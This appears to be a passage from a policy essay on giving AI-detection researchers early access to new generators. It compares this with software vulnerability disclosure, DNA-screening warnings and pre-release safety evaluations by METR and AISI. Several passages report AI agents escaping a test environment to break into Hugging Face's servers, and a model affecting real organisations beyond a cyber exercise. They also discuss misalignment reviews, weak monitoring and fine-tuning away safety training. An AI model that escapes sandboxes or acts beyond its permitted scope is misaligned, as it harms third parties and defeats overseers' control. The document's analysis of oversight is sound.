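A leak of a closed model's weights would be permanent. Anyone with a copy could generate text without the developer's usual watermark, or train the model to evade a detector. The developer would also lose some of its business, because competitors could study or run a model that was expensive to train.

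The extra harm from a stolen model might fade as public models improve. People can already produce unmarked text with open-weight models, and the stolen model would offer them less once those models caught up with it. Judging by AISI's figures for security tasks, that might take only months. But the developer would never regain control of the stolen model, and people could do a great deal of damage with months of access to a much more capable model.

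If five detection teams each had a 1% risk of leaking a closed model's weights, the developer would face about a 5% chance of a permanent leak in exchange for getting detectors perhaps two weeks sooner. Few developers would agree to that, and most detection teams can work with samples or a hosted interface instead. If a researcher's login to that interface leaked, the developer could cancel it the same day.

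## Early warning in software security: Microsoft's partner programme and disclosure deadlines

Software companies have shared confidential information about security flaws with outside defenders for decades. Someone who finds a flaw that could let attackers into a program usually tells the software's maker privately, then publishes the details after a fix is released or a deadline passes. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Some makers also warn security companies shortly before releasing a fix, so that those companies can protect their customers. Both practices give defenders a head start, but information has leaked from each.

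### From private report to publication

A typical disclosure has four steps:

1. The finder sends the maker a private report explaining how the flaw works.
2. The two sides agree on an embargo, during which neither talks about the flaw in public.
3. The maker writes and tests a fix, and may share it under the same embargo with companies that distribute the software.
4. The maker releases the fix. The finder publishes the technical details then or a few weeks later.

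The embargo exists because an attacker can use a description of the flaw immediately, while users can do little until they have a fix. But an attacker may also find the flaw independently, and the maker might leave it unfixed for years if it faced no deadline, so most finders set one.

Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and makers, has long used a 45-day deadline. Distributors of the Linux operating system warn each other through a private mailing list with a customary limit of 14 days. That is often enough because they mainly have to test and package a fix that someone else has written.

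| Situation | When the details become public |
|---|---|
| Project Zero, fix released within 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero, no fix within 90 days | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, fix expected by day 104 | Day 120, if Project Zero grants an extension |
| Project Zero, flaw already under attack and still unfixed after a week | Day 7 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Day 45, barring special circumstances |
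| Linux distributors' list | At most 14 days after the list learns of the flaw |

The rules for extensions and for flaws under attack come from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. Suppose the team reports a flaw on 1 March. If the maker releases a fix on 1 April, the team publishes the details on 1 May, which gives users a month to install it. If the maker does nothing, the team publishes the details on 30 May. Google Project Zero (2019) says it includes these terms in every report, so the maker knows them from the start.

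In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces much earlier that a flaw exists. About a week after reporting a flaw, it names the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). An AI developer could similarly announce that a new voice model is due in June. Detection teams could then set aside staff and computers without getting access to the model. Many developers would probably refuse, though, because they often keep launch dates secret from competitors.

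### Microsoft's terms for security companies

A security fix can help attackers as well as users, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what changed, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the new one. Security companies once had to start work at the same time as the attackers. In August 2008 Microsoft announced the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to give security companies a head start, as Bekker (2008) reported from the Black Hat security conference in *More Equal than Others*.

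MAPP's partners use the information to write rules that recognise and block attacks. If a flaw lets someone take over a server by sending a file name of more than 500 characters, for example, a partner's product can reject every request with a file name that long. This gives customers some protection until they install Microsoft's fix. Microsoft provides technical details, malicious web addresses and the digital fingerprints of harmful files, and occasionally proof-of-concept code, which is a working demonstration of the attack. Partners can test their rules against this code, but anyone who steals it has much of what they need for a real attack.

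Microsoft releases most of its fixes on one Tuesday a month and gives partners different amounts of notice:

| Tier | Notice before the fixes | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | The only tier open to companies that must report flaws to others, such as a government |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | No such duty to report |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | A record of deploying protections and sharing data on threats |
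| Validate | Not published | By invitation, for partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

Every partner must sign a non-disclosure agreement and show that it can keep Microsoft's data safe. It must also sell security products or services that protect Microsoft's customers, and write its own protections instead of relying on another company's. Companies that sell tools for attacking networks can't join, even if their customers use the tools only to test their own defences. A similar rule for voice models would exclude detection companies that also make generators, such as Resemble AI.

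Partners must also show that they used the information. They send feedback on the data ten days after each release, and after 30 days they report which flaws they covered and what their products recorded. Microsoft can suspend partners that don't meet these requirements. The published agreements between voice developers and detection companies contain nothing similar, so a detection company could accept thousands of early clips and never improve its product. An AI developer could ask for a comparable report, limited to overall detection and false-positive rates.

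Microsoft publishes its criteria, takes applications and lists its partners by name, which makes MAPP more open than the voice deals. It still makes "membership decisions in its sole discretion", according to its partner list page. Its criteria also exclude most AI detection researchers. Universities and non-profits rarely sell security products, and Microsoft turns away companies whose products detect attacks but don't block them.

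Incident responders and other defenders who don't qualify can join a separate scheme. They get no early guidance, but Microsoft gives them fingerprints of its genuine files, which helps them avoid false positives. AI developers can't give detection researchers an equivalent, because it would have to list everything people have written or photographed.

### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

In July 2025 attackers broke into the SharePoint servers of more than 400 organisations, according to the Dutch security company Eye Security. SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. The attacks affected only servers that customers ran themselves. Many people suspected a leak from MAPP because of the timing. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a security company in the programme, said that partners had received warnings on three dates.

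| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher demonstrates the attack at a hacking contest in Berlin and gives Microsoft the details privately |
| 24 June | Microsoft warns some partners |
| 3 July | A further warning goes out |
| 7 July | A last warning goes out, and the earliest attacks that Microsoft later identified begin |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases its first fixes |
| About 18 July | Mass attacks begin, using a way around those fixes |
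| From 20 July | Microsoft releases stronger fixes |

The warnings came 14 days, five days and one day before the fixes. The last two intervals match tiers that MAPP still has, so the three warnings probably went to different groups of partners. If a partner leaked the flaw, the partners warned on 24 June had almost two weeks to do it.

Childs thought a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation, and Microsoft investigated that possibility. Nobody has publicly established that a partner leaked anything. The attackers might have found the flaw themselves, or learned of it through someone connected with the contest. An attack one day before a fix is suspicious, but the timing is consistent with any of these explanations.

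A leak would also explain only part of the damage. Most of the known break-ins came after 8 July, when anyone could study Microsoft's fixes and look for a way around them. Better secrecy in June might have prevented the earliest attacks, but a complete first fix would probably have prevented many more.

Microsoft blamed three hacking groups that it linked to China, and MAPP has Chinese partners. A 2021 Chinese regulation gives companies 48 hours to report software flaws to the government. A company that obeys such a law could pass on information Microsoft shared in confidence without intending harm, and no contract with Microsoft can override the law.

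In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped giving proof-of-concept code to companies in countries that require them to report software flaws to the government, and would send them a general written description instead. Microsoft's current terms also limit these companies to six hours' notice before a flaw is made public. A Chinese partner could therefore wait until the flaw was public and still meet China's 48-hour reporting deadline. Microsoft did not expel the companies, and its partner list in November 2026 still included Alibaba, Antiy and Baidu.

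This approach limits the damage from a leak without requiring Microsoft to prove who was responsible. But because it treats partners according to the laws they are subject to rather than their conduct, a careful Chinese company gets six hours while a careless company elsewhere might get five days. Microsoft also asks applicants to disclose any duty to report flaws. AI developers could ask detection teams a similar question, since some public universities, for instance, may have to release documents to members of the public who request them.

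The evidence was much clearer in an earlier case. In March 2012, shortly after Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely, code that exploited the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised data from his private report in the code. Microsoft announced in *MAPP Update* that a partner, Hangzhou DPTech, had broken its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft removed the company from the programme and tightened controls.

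An AI developer could make a leak of samples equally easy to trace by sending each team a different set.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In MAPP, one company controls both the fix and its release date. Far more people had to keep quiet about two flaws in PHP, a free programming language for websites. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) cites a survey that found PHP on about 70% of websites whose programming language is known. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a PHP website's server.

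PHP's own developers noticed signs of one flaw in 2024 but knew of no practical way to exploit it. Every fix they considered had drawbacks, and work stalled for months because the security team needed everyone to agree. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure". No outside finder had set a deadline to force a decision.

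On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The team then made the fix its top priority and released it on 21 October, 71 days after the reports. That was within Project Zero's 90-day deadline, but under a strict 45-day deadline the flaw would have become public on 25 September, almost four weeks before the fix was released.

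PHP's developers publish source code, which other organisations turn into the versions people install. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how the fix had to pass through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others before it could reach most servers. The PHP team also gave early information to companies that filter web traffic, much as Microsoft does through MAPP. Cloudflare had rules in place before the flaws became public, which protected customers who could not update at once (Cloudflare, 2026).

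Close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo, according to a board member of the PHP Foundation. If each independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%.

The embargo held until the last two days. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the official identification numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online. A post on the forum Hacker News said the flaws affected versions going back to PHP 5 and allowed attackers to take over a server. The post gave no instructions for an attack, but it showed attackers where to look. The PHP team moved the release forward from 22 October to 14:00 UTC on the 21st. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

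Chainguard, a company that supplies secure versions of open-source software, was part of the embargo but published repaired versions at 07:41 UTC on the 21st, more than six hours before the rescheduled release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, describes the dispute that followed. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that other security companies had confirmed attacks and that the usual guidelines allow an early release in that case. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that people had only been probing servers, and that Chainguard had not consulted the PHP team. Barnes sides with the Foundation, arguing that someone is always probing, so no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it.

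The evidence on early attacks is mixed. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the identification numbers leaked. Amazon also reported some exploitation before the release. The Foundation said its team had found no working attack code by then, but this reflects only what the team knew at the time. The early attempts might have come from a private leak, or attackers could have found the flaws on their own.

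On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Lorenc says Chainguard found the problem the same night, using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. It received the full details only the next day. If a hint that vague is enough to find a flaw, Project Zero's early announcements may carry more risk than they did when the trial began in 2025.

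The early warning still seems to have helped. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, wrote nine days after the release that the embargo had "largely held" and that the mass attacks many people expected had not come. The difficulty of exploiting the flaws may have helped just as much. Many servers remained unpatched.

A group of detection teams could have the same argument as Chainguard and the Foundation. Suppose 20 teams have early samples and have promised not to release their new detectors before the generator's launch. If the generator leaks a week early, the promise protects nobody, because people can already make fakes with it. The agreement should end the embargo on detectors if a leak is confirmed, and name someone to decide whether one has happened.

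### Who holds the secret

The finder of a software flaw usually works outside the company that made the software, and has some power over it because they can publish the details if the company does nothing. Detection researchers have no such power over an AI developer, because they can't find an unreleased generator by studying released ones and have nothing to publish if the developer ignores them. A deadline like Project Zero's would therefore have to come from a law or a contract.

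A software flaw also endangers users before it becomes public, but an unreleased generator threatens almost nobody until the developer releases it or someone steals it. While PHP's developers worked on their fix, every affected server was open to anyone who discovered the flaw. Keeping a flaw secret longer prolongs that exposure, whereas a developer that holds back a generator mostly loses sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor.

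Detection teams could therefore have a longer head start than MAPP's partners without putting the public at greater risk, especially if they hold only samples. They may not need much longer, since six hours would be enough to retrain an image detector like Fleet, and five days would leave time to check it for false positives.

### What ends the embargo

A software embargo normally ends when a fix is ready, but it can also end at a deadline or when attacks begin. The PHP team had reserved the right to release early if attacks began. In each case the date depends on what would best protect users. An AI developer, by contrast, chooses a launch date mainly for commercial reasons, and may bring it forward after a competitor's announcement. Unless an agreement requires it, the developer won't delay the launch until detectors are ready.

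A contract could guarantee researchers a minimum period instead of a date. If the developer promised ten days between delivering samples of the final version and launching the generator, a late change to the model would delay the launch instead of shortening the researchers' time. Researchers would want that protection, but developers would dislike the risk of delay.

The end of the embargo also affects defenders differently in software security. Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw, and Volker Dusch, who worked on the PHP disclosure, told Barnes that people can now turn a fix into an attack much faster than before. Releasing a generator gives people trying to evade detection access to it, but doesn't show them how the new detectors work.

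### Whether a fix exists

A correct fix removes a flaw from every computer that installs it, whereas a detector leaves the generator unchanged and sometimes misses generated content or flags genuine content. The rules that MAPP's partners write are a closer comparison, because they also miss some attacks and occasionally block something harmless. But those rules only have to work until the customer installs Microsoft's fix, and nothing similar ever replaces a detector. Pindrop calls voices from unfamiliar generators "zero-day", borrowing the security term for a flaw that has no fix yet, but retraining a detector on those voices doesn't fix the problem in the way a software update would.

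Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe made a broader version of this point in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than it helps defenders. Their answer depends on several factors:

- whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway;
- whether each side is able to use it;
- how much effort publication would bring to finding a defence;
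- whether an effective defence is possible;
- how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it.

Software flaws usually do well on the last two, because the maker can write a fix and send it to millions of computers over the internet. Many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions, which are much harder to change. A bank, for example, has no quick way to stop its customers from believing a cloned voice. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warned AI researchers against simply adopting the security field's habit of disclosure.

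Their argument is weaker against early access than against publication, because they were mainly concerned with knowledge that reaches attackers and defenders alike. A detection team that receives samples privately gains something evaders don't have, which improves the defenders' position on the first factor. But their doubts about possible defences still apply. If people can paraphrase a text until no detector recognises it, knowing about the generator two weeks early won't help much.

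Shevlane and Dafoe's warning also applies better to some kinds of detection than to others. A bank that buys Pindrop's service can act on a better detector at once by asking a flagged caller another security question. The obstacle Shevlane and Dafoe describe is much larger for a school, which can't do much with a better text detector if it still can't prove that a student cheated.

### How long the defence lasts

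A correct software fix, once installed, keeps working against the flaw it addresses, but a detector becomes less useful as people move to newer generators or learn to evade it. So detection teams would need an early warning for every important release, while a single warning can be enough for a software flaw.

Detector updates can be easier to distribute than software patches. Millions of website owners had to install the PHP fix themselves or wait for a hosting company to do it, and Project Glasswing also found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them. A company that runs its detector as an online service can update it for every customer at once. This is a reason to keep detectors on a server, which also makes them harder to train against. Newsrooms that run a free detector on their own computers would still have to install the new version.

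A leak of early samples also does less harm than a leak about a software flaw, which can let attackers break into servers that have no protection yet. Microsoft has good reasons for short notice and strict entry rules, but an AI developer that shares only samples doesn't need to be nearly as selective. MAPP's restrictions make more sense when a developer shares model weights or a watermark key.

### Warning DNA screeners before publication

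A disclosure in biology is a closer parallel to AI detection, because defenders in both fields rely on software that classifies what it receives. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to spot requests for dangerous sequences. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft began to study whether AI tools for designing proteins could produce sequences that the software would miss, and they found that some would get through. Publishing this immediately would have revealed the weakness while the companies still relied on the old software.

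The researchers instead borrowed their procedure from software security. They confidentially warned the suppliers of screening software and worked with them on updates. The suppliers distributed the updates to DNA companies before the study appeared in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). Early warning made the software much better but, as with AI detectors, did not fix it completely. The updated version still missed about 3% of the sequences most likely to function.

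The team withheld some material when the embargo ended. It sorted its data and code into tiers by how dangerous they could be and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. IBBIS checks who is asking for the material and why, and approved users sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. Material can become public later if it is no longer sensitive, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

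Detection researchers could use the same arrangement. A team could publish its error rates and deposit the trained detector, or a list of the edits that defeat it, with an independent organisation. Other researchers could then check the results without every evader getting a copy. Stray and colleagues left open who should choose the trusted users, and this arrangement would offer one answer. In the voice deals and in MAPP, the company that owns the secret chooses. IBBIS is not a commercial developer guarding a product, so it has less reason to turn away a researcher whose findings might embarrass such a company.

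The DNA researchers could decide when to publish, so they could wait until the suppliers had updated their software, and they had few suppliers to warn. Detection teams usually lack both advantages, because the developer decides when they all have to be ready, and detection involves many companies, universities and free tools.

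## Access for safety evaluators before deployment

Safety evaluators often get the kind of early access that detection researchers want. The evaluators test whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The best known are METR, a non-profit, and two government bodies, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers mostly grant this access voluntarily, so they decide how long it lasts, what the evaluators see and often what the evaluators may publish.

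### A week or two with an interface

In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The evaluators AISI and Apollo Research had even less time with Sonnet 4.5. METR had ten business days with the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can run their existing tests, but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that fail.

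Most evaluators query the model through an interface and rarely see its weights. This interface can show more than the public one. For example, METR could read Mythos 5.1's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR relied mainly on this information and on what it knew about earlier models, and ran only a few tests of its own. An evaluator in that position has to trust many of the developer's figures.

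AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Safeguards can hide what a model can do, and attackers may find a way around them. But such tests can also cause harm. AISI had given the model internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests. A detection team that only collects text or images from a generator is much less likely to cause such harm.

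OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

METR's right to publish has varied from project to project, even with the same company.

| METR's project | What METR saw | The developer's control over the public text |
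|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | The model and its reasoning | OpenAI reviewed it, and METR cut some details |
| AI agents inside four companies, February to March 2026 | Non-public information | METR needed no approval |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | An interface with visible reasoning, and information from Anthropic | Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could redact or veto it |
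| AI's effect on the pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

In the GPT-5 case, Sato, who works at METR, listed the cuts on the forum LessWrong. They included details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato wrote that none of them affected the conclusions.

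The four-company project gave METR the most freedom. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared non-public information, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that METR could publish without their approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving developers a limited time to point out factual errors and a narrow right to redact. Evaluators would keep control of the text and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. These terms would suit detection researchers too. They are better than the 30-day review that OpenAI imposed on its GPT-2 partners, because readers would at least learn that something had been redacted.

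### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

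Some of METR's evidence came from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could therefore correct the overly favourable impression the public version gave, but readers can't check METR's judgement against the examples.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after the company commented, keeping all their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a finding that threatened a planned launch would test its goodwill much more. If a company vetoes a review, the public may never learn that it took place.

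METR's reviews have also caught plain errors. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

Deeper access has come with more redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with far more internal data than for the October review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI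 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, including an unwelcome one, and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

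A developer would have fewer reasons to redact a detection study than a safety evaluation. The study's main evidence is the model's output and a few error rates, and anyone can produce similar output after the release. The developer would still have reason to redact token probabilities, which can reveal facts about the model's design, and edits that remove a watermark.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

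In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation and that Balesni had also worked on it.

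Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied any foul play in their communication with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

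OpenAI disputes this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge its account.

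METR's technical contact for the investigation no longer works at OpenAI. If Korbak is right, a company can weaken an outside evaluation without changing the evaluation's terms, because employees who fear for their jobs will answer fewer questions. The episode is weak evidence of OpenAI's attitude to evaluators if the company's own account is correct.

Detection researchers would also depend on such a contact to tell them which sampling settings the developer will use, whether the samples carry a watermark and whether the model has changed since the researchers received them. A written agreement could state what the developer's staff may share and require the developer to replace a contact who leaves. It would protect both the employees and the researchers better than an informal understanding.

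### Why querying may not be enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. It argues that evaluators who can only query a model will miss serious problems. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from better access, but the paper's reasons are convincing on their own.

Supporters of privileged access argue mainly that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. If a model fails dangerously on one in 100,000 ordinary prompts, an evaluator who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 97% chance of seeing no failures. A service that uses the model to answer ten million prompts a day would still produce about 100 failures daily. Evaluators can improve their odds by choosing suspicious prompts, but then the result depends on how well they guess. A developer who knows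 the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

Access to the weights, or to an interface that can run the same calculations on them, allows other kinds of test:

- **Calculated attacks.** Evaluators can compute which change to a prompt brings the model closest to a failure, instead of searching by trial and error.
- **Fine-tuning.** A model may refuse a dangerous request only because of its safety training. Retraining on a few harmful examples can undo almost all of that training and reveal the ability underneath.
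- **Looking inside.** Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal state whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against such flattery than any number of harmless answers.

They also want evaluators to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Evaluators can use these to learn why a problem arose and which tests the developer has already done.

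Casper and colleagues don't think privileged access requires giving evaluators a copy of the model's weights. Evaluators could run their tests through a special interface, or write them on a mock version of the model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. They could also work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues think a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, because rival companies keep trying to hire them. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works with several companies might also pass on knowledge by accident.

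Attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. The theft of a key to an unreleased model would have been much more serious, though the developer could have cancelled the key.

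In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend ordinary querying as the necessary minimum because it tests the system as it behaves, works for any design and carries less risk than deeper access. They leave open when an audit needs more. Charnock, Casper and colleagues suggest that querying may be enough for a minor update, while a large gain in ability calls for token probabilities or fine-tuning, and a radically more capable model may justify full access to its internals. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 and is now policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

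Most detection research needs less access than Casper and colleagues want for evaluators, because it measures how well detectors work on typical outputs instead of searching for rare failures. If a detector catches 90% of 5,000 random samples, the true detection rate on similar material is almost certainly within about one percentage point of that. Looking inside the generator would not improve the estimate much. Their argument for more access does apply to probability tests, to methods like GAN-Scanner that run the generator, and to anyone looking for the outputs a detector handles worst.

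Sending tests to the developer works less well for detection than for safety evaluation. An evaluator risks little by letting a developer run a test for bioweapons knowledge, provided the developer doesn't train on it. But if a detection team sends its detector, the developer gets the scores it would need to train the model to evade detection.

### Laws and codes on outside testing

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from its marking code, goes furthest in requiring outside evaluation before release. It applies to the most capable models of companies that sign it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that these companies must involve independent outside assessors under certain conditions. The code calls for "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues report that it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.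 METR had ten days with Mythos 5.1, half that time, though other evaluators may have had longer.

The code lists four main risks for companies to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest to detection, because fake news and cloned voices can manipulate people. But an evaluator can measure how persuasive a model is without testing whether any detector recognises its output.

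Illinois will require large developers of frontier models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, under what the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first state law to do so. Yearly audits suit some safety questions. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its release. But yearly audits would do little for detection researchers, who need material from each new generator shortly before its release.

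In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce child abuse imagery. Making such images is a crime, so testers without permission risk prosecution. The measure would remove that legal obstacle but would not require developers to give anyone access. It also covers only whether a model can generate these images, not whether a detector can recognise them. Researchers who want to help police distinguish generated abuse images from photographs of real children face a similar obstacle, because their classifiers need examples that are illegal to make or keep.

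Members of the US Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). The bill's full title includes "Independent Evaluation". Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they can abandon a pledge more easily than a legal duty.

None of these measures appears to give detection researchers access to a model before its release. Even for evaluators, requiring an audit doesn't guarantee that it will be independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites earlier research on supposedly external audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes veto bad results.

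### A finding before release, a tool after it

Safety evaluators need to start earlier than detection researchers because their findings are most valuable while the developer can still add a safeguard or postpone the launch, whereas a detector has to work once the public is using the model. If a developer plans to launch in 30 business days, an evaluator who starts now and takes 20 days leaves the developer ten to respond. A detection team could start when the evaluator finishes and use those ten days to retrain its detector and check it for false positives.

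Starting later also gives the detection team a version closer to the one the public will get. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer fit the final version. Even so, signs of a dangerous ability in an early version are a useful warning to evaluators. A detector, however, can fail after a change that has little to do with the model's abilities. OpenAI found that a different sampling method reduced one GPT-2 detector to guessing. If the developer changes the model late, it should send the detection team new samples.

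Safety evaluators and detection researchers also need different versions of the model. Evaluators often want one without safeguards, to measure its full ability. Detection researchers mostly want the version ordinary users will get, with the same settings and the same watermark. Their version can usually keep its safeguards, which makes it less dangerous if their access leaks. They might need some safeguards off to study fakes the developer tries to block, such as pictures of politicians, but the developer could generate those samples itself.

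A developer can work with a few evaluators because everyone benefits from the same finding. Suppose each evaluator has an independent 50% chance of discovering a dangerous ability. The chance that at least one finds it is 88% with three evaluators and 97% with five, so a sixth adds little. Detectors are different because each one protects only its own users. If 20 companies sell detectors to equal numbers of customers and only three get early samples, 85% of customers still have an old detector on release day. Sending samples to all 20 companies costs little, whereas giving 20 evaluators a model without safeguards would be expensive and risky.

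Safety evaluators have a stronger claim than detection researchers to a legal right of access. Their findings can delay a launch, which gives a developer a reason to keep out the toughest evaluators, and a danger that evaluators miss could do irreversible harm. A detection researcher without early access can usually start work on release day, so the public loses only days or weeks of better detection.

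A legal duty to give detection researchers access would be much easier to write and enforce than one for safety evaluators. For evaluators, regulators must decide what counts as "appropriate" access and what should happen after a bad result. A law on detection access could require developers to give every qualified team that asks a set number of samples from the final version, a fixed number of days before launch. A regulator could check whether the samples arrived on time without judging whether the model was safe to release.
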